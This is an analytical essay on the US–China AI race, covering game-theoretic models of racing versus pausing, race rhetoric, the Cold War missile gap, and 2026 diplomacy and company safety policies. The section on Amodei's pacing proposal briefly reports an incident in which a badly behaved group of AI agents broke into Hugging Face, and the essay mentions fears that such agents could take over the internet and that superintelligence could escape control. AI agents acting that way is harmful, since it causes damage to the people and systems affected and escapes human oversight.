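The country that is behind may be the most tempted to deploy a new technology before learning how to make it safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states do this. If hostility is moderate or the trailing country is weak, that country waits unless it catches up. If hostility is intense, a capable trailing country may cut corners in the hope of overtaking the leader.

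*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain for such cases. The country that is behind agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares some of its other discoveries. Both can have good reason to keep the agreement without outside enforcement. But the leader has an incentive to offer the bargain only if its lead is large enough, and with Chinese models a few months behind American ones, the American lead may already be too small.

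### Why a race to superintelligence may be a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the assumptions behind racing, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, a race is so dangerous that each state should prefer mutual restraint.

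Their first reason is that a nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it was finished. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of this:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- It might hide the project, but that is unlikely to work with data centres on such a scale.
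- Its rivals might expect to win themselves. The race would then be so close that the United States would have no spare time for safety.

They derive their other two reasons, loss of control and dictatorship at home, from the assumption of a decisive advantage. Rivals could keep up with slow progress, so the leader can gain such an advantage only if its AI improves extremely quickly, which leaves little time to develop ways to control it. The few people in charge of the system would then have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

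Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with simple payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

Verification therefore doesn't have to be perfect, and the worse the catastrophe, the less trust the two sides need. The RAND game gives the same result. In the example with a shared loss of 30, a country should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to be careful too. If the loss were 200, a one in ten chance would be enough.

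Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state races despite the danger. The United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it does not build one, it believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will, and it sees that outcome as equally bad whether or not China controls the system. A state that cares only about survival will choose the 10 percent risk. If inspections reduced the chance of China building one to 5 percent, the same state would hold back.

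The argument depends heavily on assuming that states want security rather than supremacy. If a government greatly values dominance for its own sake, it may gain so much from racing while the other side holds back that the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. The White House's declared aim of global dominance does not sound purely defensive, although politicians may say such things to impress voters.

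Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspections. Following the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, they argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see its military secrets. They think an agreement on superintelligence would largely avoid this problem, because the data centres would be visible from outside and no economy yet depends on superintelligence. They concede that inspections would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites. Telling a forbidden project from ordinary commercial research may also be as hard as it is under the sabotage proposal.

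### The cost at which a country would pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, combine the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in one model. Their paper has not been through peer review, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Two states each decide whether to race or pause, and five quantities determine what they should do:

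- The *capability gap* is the leader's head start. It is 0 when the two are at parity.
- The *winner's advantage* (W) is how much better it is to win the race than to lose it when no catastrophe occurs. It runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The *cost of catastrophe* (C) is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C to both sides.
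- *Uncertainty* (σ) is presented as doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas it determines how much a small advantage affects the chance of winning: the higher the uncertainty, the smaller the effect.
- *Safety* (s) is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

If the rival's safety is r, a state's expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is:

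chance of winning × [s − (1 − s) × C] + chance of losing × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C]

The first bracketed expression is the value of winning, adjusted for the chance that the state's own system causes a catastrophe. The second is the value of losing, which depends on how careful the rival was.

At parity, each state has an even chance of winning if both race or both pause. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds by k = e^((1 − s)/σ), where σ is the uncertainty. When σ is 0.2, k is about 2.12 and the racing state wins 68 percent of the time. When σ is 0.1, k is about 4.48 and it wins 82 percent of the time.

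The formula gives these payoffs at parity, with a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.2:

| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Both race | Pause while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

With a cost of 0.5, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 1.5, it does best by matching its rival, as in a trust dilemma. With a cost of 2.5, it does best by pausing even if its rival races. This last result is impossible in the RAND game but can occur here because the danger depends on who wins, so a careful state that still has a chance of winning makes a catastrophe less likely.

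Roussel and colleagues derive the exact costs at which a state changes its choice. Let L be its chance of losing if both sides make the same choice, which is 0.5 at parity. It should pause in response to a rival's pause if:

C ≥ W × L × (1 − 1/k) / (1 − s) − 1

It should pause even though its rival is racing if:

C ≥ s × W × L × (k − 1) / (1 − s) − 1

For an uncertainty of 0.2 and a winner's advantage of 1, the first formula gives 0.5 × 0.528 / 0.15 − 1, or about 0.76. The second gives 0.85 × 0.5 × 1.117 / 0.15 − 1, or about 2.16. Other assumptions lead to very different results:

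| Uncertainty | Winner's advantage | Cost above which a state matches a pause | Cost above which it pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

With a winner's advantage of 1, losing safely is worth 0. A figure of 0.76 therefore means a catastrophe is worse than losing safely by about three quarters of the difference between winning and losing. A government should pause alone in all three rows if it thinks human extinction is worse than losing by ten times that difference, and should race in all three if it thinks Chinese dominance is almost as bad as extinction.

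The two thresholds for each side produce what Roussel and colleagues call four worlds:

- In *Preemption*, both states race, and that is the only equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- In *Trust*, both pause if each expects the other to pause, and otherwise both race.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both pause.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses while the country that is behind races.

Subversion occurs only when one side has a clear lead. Suppose the leader would win 80 percent of the time if both sides made the same choice, with an uncertainty of 0.2 and a winner's advantage of 1. For any cost between about 0.27 and 1.81, the leader should pause and its rival should race. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 65 percent, but also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 5 percent. The rival has much less to lose because it would probably be beaten anyway.

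This supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead can allow a country to be more cautious. But the leader in this example does not get its rival to stop, and the remaining danger comes entirely from the country that is behind.

### What race talk and warnings do to the numbers

If officials believe what they hear, race talk increases the advantage they see in winning, because it describes defeat as intolerable. The argument that rapid deployment harms all parties increases how bad they expect a catastrophe to be.

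Two governments at parity that put the harm from a catastrophe at 1, with an uncertainty of 0.1, will race if they think the winner takes everything, because they would match a pause only if they put the harm at 1.59 or more. If they put the winner's advantage at 0.7, that threshold falls to 0.81 and a mutual pause becomes stable. The change happens at an advantage of about 0.77. A mutual pause would also be stable if they still thought the winner takes everything but warnings persuaded them to put the harm at 2. Neither change would be nearly enough to make either government pause alone.

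Race talk may also make the contest seem more decisive, for instance when people say a few months' lead would be permanent. In the model, this amounts to lower uncertainty. With a winner's advantage of 1 and a cost of 1, governments can sustain a mutual pause if uncertainty is 0.2 but race if it is 0.1.

Warnings achieve little if they persuade only one side. Suppose Washington puts the cost at 2 and Beijing puts it at 0.5, with an uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1. Beijing will race even if Washington pauses. Washington would join a mutual pause, but it would pause alone only if it put the cost at 8.86 or more, so it races too.

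Convincing officials that superintelligence would be almost unimaginably powerful makes victory look more valuable and loss of control look more dangerous. In the model, a strong enough fear of catastrophe outweighs the appeal of winning, but this is partly because Roussel and colleagues cap the winner's advantage at 1 and put no limit on the harm from a catastrophe.

They think the perceived cost is rising and that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, President Biden's order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Trump has since put Biden's measures under review, so the American government, at least, has not moved steadily in one direction.

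### What the models leave out

The word "pause" is misleading in the model by Roussel and colleagues. One side always wins, even if both pause, so a state that pauses must still be developing superintelligence, but slowly and with perfect safety. A ban on building it would be different, because a state that raced while the other complied would be certain to win.

Suppose a world without superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each side, the value the model gives a mutual pause. With a winner's advantage of 1, a state would match its rival's restraint only if the cost were above about 2.33, whatever the uncertainty. It would never hold back alone, since that would give its rival a certain victory without making the rival's system any safer. The model therefore makes a stronger case for careful development than for a moratorium.

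The 15 percent risk is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. In an earlier survey, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent on average, while median estimates for human extinction are often around 5 percent. These surveys covered advanced AI in general and did not measure how much danger a race adds, or whether a pause would remove it.

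Unexpectedly, a higher racing risk makes states more willing to match a pause but less willing to pause alone. At parity, with an uncertainty of 0.2 and a winner's advantage of 1, the two thresholds move from 0.76 and 2.16 to 1.21 and 1.70 when the risk is 5 percent, and to 0.29 and 3.06 when it is 30 percent. This happens because the model ties speed to danger, so a more reckless rival is also a faster one. In reality that link doesn't always hold, because some safety measures take little time and some dangerous shortcuts save little.

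Treating each country as a single player leaves out the companies, which have their own reasons to hurry. Roussel and colleagues also mention elections, which encourage governments to put short-term gains ahead of national interests. A president who wanted to pause would first have to stop American companies from racing each other, and *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that adding teams usually increases the danger.

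Real players may not follow the models either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested human participants in a simplified race. Participants who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and a high risk to themselves made them more careful. Their general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not explain their choices. The result may not apply to governments, but it fits the prediction that a competitor's position can matter more than its temperament.

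Most of these models also have each side choose once, whereas real governments can watch each other and respond. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In the example with a shared cost of 10, suppose both countries promise to be careful and to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. A country that cheats can expect 70 if AGI arrives before its rival responds, and 50 otherwise. If there is a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving in that time, cheating is worth 52 on average, less than the 60 from keeping the promise. Cheating is the better choice only if the chance is above 50 percent. This calculation leaves out what the countries earn from ordinary AI products in the meantime, which could change the result.

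So even a prisoner's dilemma need not end in a race if each country can detect cheating quickly and AGI is not about to arrive. A government that expects AGI within months has much less reason to keep a promise not to race than one that expects it in decades.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. The further the leading firm gets beyond what is safe, the more likely a disaster becomes. When the danger, the pace of safety research and the firms' current earnings are all low, racing is the only equilibrium. When all three are high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the firms hold back. In between, either can happen. Firms with high earnings are readier to hold back, perhaps partly because they have more to lose.

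Warnings about danger can also fail to slow a race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers a technology that, once developed far enough, leaves a permanent chance of collapse even if every firm stops. Firms that already face a severe risk have little future left to protect, so a small increase in danger hardly matters to them. They slow down only if the next step would make the risk much worse. But Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that accumulating risks could create the conditions for cooperation, so it probably matters whether stopping can still avert the danger.

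The simple two-by-two games leave out inspectors, false alarms and secret projects. They show what a country should do given how much it trusts its rival, but not how that trust could develop. Fudenberg and Koh add secrecy by letting firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them. Pacing then becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can get well ahead before its rival notices. Inspectors who checked only released products would also miss these hidden capabilities.

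## How race talk changes what rival states do

In a trust dilemma, a government holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same. It rarely knows the rival's plans, so it has to guess from budgets, data centres, export rules and speeches. Critics of the race framing fear that speeches, though the easiest of these to produce, can still start a race that would not otherwise have happened.

The process they fear has five steps:

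1. Leaders hear a rival talk of winning and infer that it wants to dominate them.
2. They spend more on AI and restrict what the rival can buy.
3. The rival sees the spending and the restrictions and responds in kind.
4. Both sides drop safety steps that cost time.
5. When one side offers restraint, the other suspects a trap, so the race goes on even if both have come to fear it.

Once the rival has responded, softer language may not help much, because it would not close the rival's new chip factories or restore the trade that the restrictions ended. A description can therefore be false when politicians first use it and true a few years later. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that fails because customers believe a rumour of its failure and rush to withdraw their money.

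It is easy to find examples of China responding to other countries' policies. China's State Council justified its 2017 AI plan partly by pointing to other countries' AI strategies, and Chinese chipmakers gained a large share of their home market after the American export controls. It is harder to tell how much race talk influenced those policies or how China understood them.

### How much a speech can change

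Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing sees a 20 percent chance that Washington wants to dominate it. American companies then build huge data centres, which would happen 90 percent of the time if Washington sought dominance and 60 percent of the time if it wanted only prosperity. Beijing's estimate therefore rises only to 27 percent.

Now suppose the US president declares that America must dominate AI. If a government seeking dominance would say this 80 percent of the time and a peaceful one 40 percent, the speech raises Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington seeks dominance from 27 to 43 percent. Suppose Beijing also expects a peaceful Washington to be careful and a dominance-seeking one to race. Its estimate of the chance that Washington will be careful then falls from 73 to 57 percent. In the RAND game with a shared loss of 30, a player did better by being careful only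 if the chance that its rival would be careful too was above two-thirds, so the speech moves Beijing from holding back to racing.

The speech has this effect only because a peaceful government would be less likely to make it. If every American politician talks of winning because voters like it, Chinese officials learn nothing from one more speech. The effect therefore depends largely on whether foreign officials take such talk as a statement of intent or as ordinary campaigning, and they may interpret it differently from journalists in their own country.

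The philosopher Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early case against race talk in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separated the dangers of the rhetoric from those of an actual race. The rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages "us" and "them" thinking and makes it harder to discuss risks and work together across borders. An actual race also tempts competitors to cut corners on safety and governance, and raises the risk of conflict. If somebody wins, the winner may then misuse its power.

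Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted AI researchers to help replace the race story with one about shared benefits. Their paper argues about what the rhetoric could do, but they did not measure how any government had reacted to it. They also wrote four years before the 2022 chip controls, so they could not assess whether the rhetoric would matter much compared with a policy of that size.

Kerry McInerney's article *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) examines why Americans might readily believe that China is hostile. It connects the old Western fears behind talk of an AI arms race with the political scientist Samuel Huntington's idea of a "clash of civilizations". Someone who believes in such a clash may see hostility as part of China's nature. A change in Chinese policy will then do little to reassure them, and they can more easily dismiss an offer of restraint.

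An analysis of language cannot show how much that language influenced a particular decision. Americans can have racist ideas about China and also have sound reasons to worry about its government. American officials badly overestimated the Soviet Union too, so fears about Asia are not necessary for them to overestimate a rival.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and politicians called the expected difference the "missile gap". American intelligence agencies set out their joint view in National Intelligence Estimates.

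| Date of the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 possible in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 launchers |

The figure of 500 missiles was more than 100 times too high. It described how many the Soviet Union could build, but many people took it as a forecast of how many it would build. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made this error more likely by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He had few missiles and hoped to frighten the Americans into caution, but his boasts gave their politicians a reason to demand more weapons.

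John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Soon after he took office, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no gap in the Soviet Union's favour. Kennedy still sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes that spring, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, which was behind, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to compensate. By the end of the decade it had about 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

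This fits the first three steps quite well. A mistaken belief, fed by boasts, helped cause a build-up, and within ten years the Soviet Union had the large missile force that Americans had wrongly feared. But the theory doesn't easily explain why Kennedy kept building after McNamara, his defense secretary, had dismissed the gap in a briefing. Campaign promises and military interests probably kept the programme going. The Air Force, which operated the land-based missiles, had also given the highest estimates of Soviet strength in 1960, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest.

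President Eisenhower heard the same alarm but resisted demands for a crash programme, because photographs from U-2 spy planes had made him doubt the gap. So a leader with better information can refuse to go along with race talk, though refusing does some political damage.

Trying to get that information could also be dangerous. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 that was looking for missile sites, and a summit in Paris collapsed days later. Despite their suspicion of each other, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, that banned most nuclear tests.

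By September 1961 satellite photographs had largely settled how many missiles the Soviet Union had. AI is harder to check because satellites can't photograph what an unreleased model can do. Anyone can compare released models, which limits how wrong Washington can be about Alibaba's products, but a false belief about a secret Chinese project might last much longer than belief in the missile gap did.

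### A plan to slow down and the replies to it

In September 2026 Amodei, the chief executive of an American AI company, proposed both restraint and tougher treatment of China. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

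His plan also had three parts, none of which required companies to stop training new models. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

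Alongside his AI slowdown plan, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he also called for a crackdown on unauthorised distillation and for democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

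From an American point of view, if China is short of chips, American companies can slow down without falling behind, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the country's lead. From Beijing's point of view, the same arrangement would have China agree to slow down while the United States kept its lead and China's access to chips got worse.

KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports the first replies, which came within two days. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" "packed with containment provisions targeting China". On Monday 14 September, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody. The same day, Trump described efforts to get his administration to slow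 AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

The Chinese state press treated a slowdown as a way for America to hold China back, while the American president treated it as a way for China to win. This is close to what the fifth step predicts, even though neither government had formally proposed a slowdown to the other.

But the essay did contain provisions for limiting China's AI, so the Chinese reply was not simply a misreading prompted by the word "race". Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" may have sharpened the reaction, but the request to withhold chips would have been unwelcome however it was worded.

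In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an October proposal, law professor Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's trade to get a mutual deal. Such a threat could raise the economic cost to Beijing of refusing. It could also persuade Chinese officials that the agreement was meant to keep them second, a suspicion the deal has to overcome.

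ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives Beijing another reason for caution. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. It compares them to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would lose some of that help, so a slowdown might shrink the American lead less than people expect. That makes restraint easier for Washington to offer, but also makes the offer look less generous.

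Critics outside China are also suspicious of a leader who suggests slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably to Amodei, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He agreed that a race for market share was dangerous, but doubted that the companies in it should be trusted to police themselves. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. He also asked how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wanted.

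People can also exaggerate hostile statements when they repeat them. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, wrote that Xi Jinping had called the essay a "Cold War playbook", but KPBS traced the phrase to the *Global Times* editorial. The newspaper is state-owned, but its editorial commits Xi to much less than his own statement would, and a reader who missed the difference would think relations were worse than they were.

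### What Trump and Xi agreed

Despite the quarrel over the essay, the two governments discussed AI in their regular trade negotiations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Chinese commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had also held talks on AI in 2024, under President Biden.

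During the visit, from 23 to 25 September, the two sides agreed to hold further talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI-related incidents. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that the next round would be in November (*Urgent*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet "by November" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

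The two governments gave the talks different names. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", so the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the presidents had agreed on the term, but Xinhua's bulletin called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. A Washington official who speaks of leading in "superintelligence" may therefore mean ordinary AI, which could cause trouble if a Chinese listener takes the word in its usual sense. China's government welcomed the talks as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

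Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had fairly ambitious aims for the next meeting, in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he wanted the two sides to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the direct channel for serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

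However, the agreement is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. In the Chinese version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't mention military operations. Bessent also didn't say how either side would check whether a person had made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

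It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue was a separate meeting. The accounts of Shenzhen describe a conversation between the presidents, and none of the results Bessent announced concerned model testing. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Trump and Xi remained far apart on wider rules for AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up their public positions in its headline. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he also called for care because the technology had "some bad elements".

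Race talk did not prevent diplomacy. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which rivals who talk of winning can no longer talk to each other. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because neither a telephone channel nor a principle about military decisions slows either country's AI development. The theory predicts that rivals will refuse restraint that would slow them down, and neither government agreed to any in September or November.

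### A safety promise that depends on the lead

A recent example of the fourth step, in which competitors drop safety measures to save time, comes from a company, Anthropic. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its safeguards were not adequate for the models it was developing. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

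The reasoning resembles a government's in the game models, where restraint by one side alone may achieve little. If every company reasons this way, none will stop unless it is well ahead and believes that it is. Companies with models of similar quality will seldom be sure of that.

Anthropic kept taking precautions. It brought in outside evaluators after September, and on 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes the announcement along with critics who want much more. By then, Karpf had already described Anthropic as winning the race. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause when behind, so a small slowdown while ahead is much what its new policy would suggest, though the delay may have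 had other causes.

The policy change is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, but it does little to show that talk about China did so. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, and the company would have faced them without any talk of a race with China.

Anthropic also uses the race framing. Its discussion of two scenarios for 2028 says that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and that America should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) praised the incident channel and wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He evidently thinks the two aims are compatible, but the replies from Beijing suggest that the Chinese government thinks they conflict.

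### Rivalry without the rhetoric

Supporters of a tough policy can answer that this argument overstates the effect of speeches. China claims Taiwan, the United States sells the island weapons, and the dispute is older than modern AI. Advanced chips have military uses, so even if Washington never spoke of a race, it would still have reasons to keep them from a possible opponent, and Beijing would still have reasons to make its own.

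Military planners also have reasons to want AI that don't depend on American talk of a race. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use it to make decisions faster than their adversaries.

Economic interests both feed and limit the rivalry. Kyle Chan told NDTV that American data centres need many Chinese components and that Beijing can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which are used in precision missiles and drones. The two countries have a trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said that leaders on both sides have to weigh AI against other issues, including the war in Iran. This would explain why Trump wrote that whoever wins AI wins, and within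 two weeks received Xi at the White House and agreed to talks.

The argument is strong and probably explains most of the chip dispute, but interests depend partly on beliefs. How far a government will go to keep chips from its rival depends on what it thinks the rival could make with them. An official who expects better factory software will accept less damage to trade than one who expects a machine that decides the balance of power, and somebody persuaded the second official to expect that. According to Transformer, that kind of belief about AGI was one reason for the 2022 controls.

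### Evidence that could separate words from interests

The most useful cases are those in which a government's words differ from its policies, as happened in November 2026. On 16 November, three days before the leaders' meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, with effect from the day of the meeting. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using such chips in foreign data centres.

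Trump spoke very warmly of Xi that week, describing a "very special relationship" and telling him that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. China's commerce ministry still said it was strongly dissatisfied with the chip rule and threatened countermeasures, which suggests that Beijing pays more attention to what Washington does than to what it says. But Xi also said that the two sides should manage such differences and prevent escalation, and Trump's friendly tone may have helped with that.

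Washington had by then closed off foreign data centres, one of the steps Amodei asked for in September, while Trump rejected the slowdown. The essay may not have influenced the rule, but a Chinese official who had called the plan containment could cite the November rule itself as proof, rather than anyone's choice of words.

Washington allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, yet Bessent reported few Chinese orders. Beijing is holding back because it wants its own chip industry and fears that Washington might cut off supplies again. That fear could come from years of hostile speeches or from years of export controls, and the number of orders doesn't show which.

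Timing could help separate the effects of race talk from those of new rules. Researchers could compare Chinese state spending after harsh American speeches that brought no new rules with spending after new rules that came with little rhetoric. If race talk matters by itself, some response should follow the speeches. The comparison would have to exclude the quality of Chinese models, because ChinaTalk's slipstream argument explains that more simply. Military budgets, or a decision to pool the country's chips in one state project, would be better signs of a reaction to a threat.

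Even then the comparison would be imperfect, since politicians tend to give harsh speeches when relations are already bad. To avoid that problem, researchers could run an experiment in which they give officials the same facts about a rival's data centres, tell half of them that the data centres are part of a race, and ask everyone what the rival intends and what their own government should do. Serving officials in Beijing are unlikely to take part, so such a study would probably cover only one side.

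The most direct evidence would be records of what leaders said to each other in private. If Chinese officials asking for money mostly cited American export rules, interests would look like the main cause, whereas quotes from speeches about dominance would suggest that rhetoric mattered more. The United States had a good count of Soviet missiles within four years of Sputnik, but historians waited decades for many of the documents that explained Khrushchev's decisions. China's records may stay closed for at least as long.

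## The claim that regulation would hand the lead to China

American politicians and companies also cite the race to argue against AI laws at home. On 28 September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, said Congress should not "hyper regulate this because we'll lose the race to China". Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?* quotes the remark from *Newsweek*. The argument is that regulation would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, allowing China to take the lead.

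Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums up its advice as "win first, tidy up later". The advice is good, he argues, only if three assumptions are all true:

1. A lead gained through speed lasts.
2. Rules slow developers enough to matter in the race.
3. Being first without rules makes a country safer than being slower with them.

He thinks all three are false, but his evidence is much better for some of this than for the rest.

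### Whether a lead lasts

People who expect a lead to last point out that leading models need data centres costing billions, that export controls keep the best chips from China, and that customers with a model built into their office software won't want to replace it. Abiri answers that AI spreads and gets cheaper too fast for these advantages to last. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. Developers made about two-thirds of the new foundation models of 2023, the large general models behind most AI products, available for anyone to use. Researchers also change jobs often and take their know-how with them.

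Most of this argument concerns models, and Chinese models are indeed only months behind American ones. A lead in chip-making can last for decades, but a law on testing models would hardly affect it.

A slow review process could use up a lead of a few months, which is what Johnson fears. But China would find it just as hard to keep a lead it gained because of American rules.

### How much rules slow developers

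Baidu held back ERNIE Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, for roughly six months while Chinese regulators carried out a compulsory security assessment. This is one of the few delays that anyone has quantified. Abiri uses the case to show that China regulates too, but it counts against his view that rules cause little delay, because six months is about as long as the whole gap between the US and China. The process later got faster. Eleven companies had approval less than a month after China's 2023 rules took effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

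American drug reviews got faster in a similar way. After Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and later added other reforms, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Abiri concludes that companies can work quickly under a predictable timetable. That may be right, but a 9.9-month review would still be longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI.

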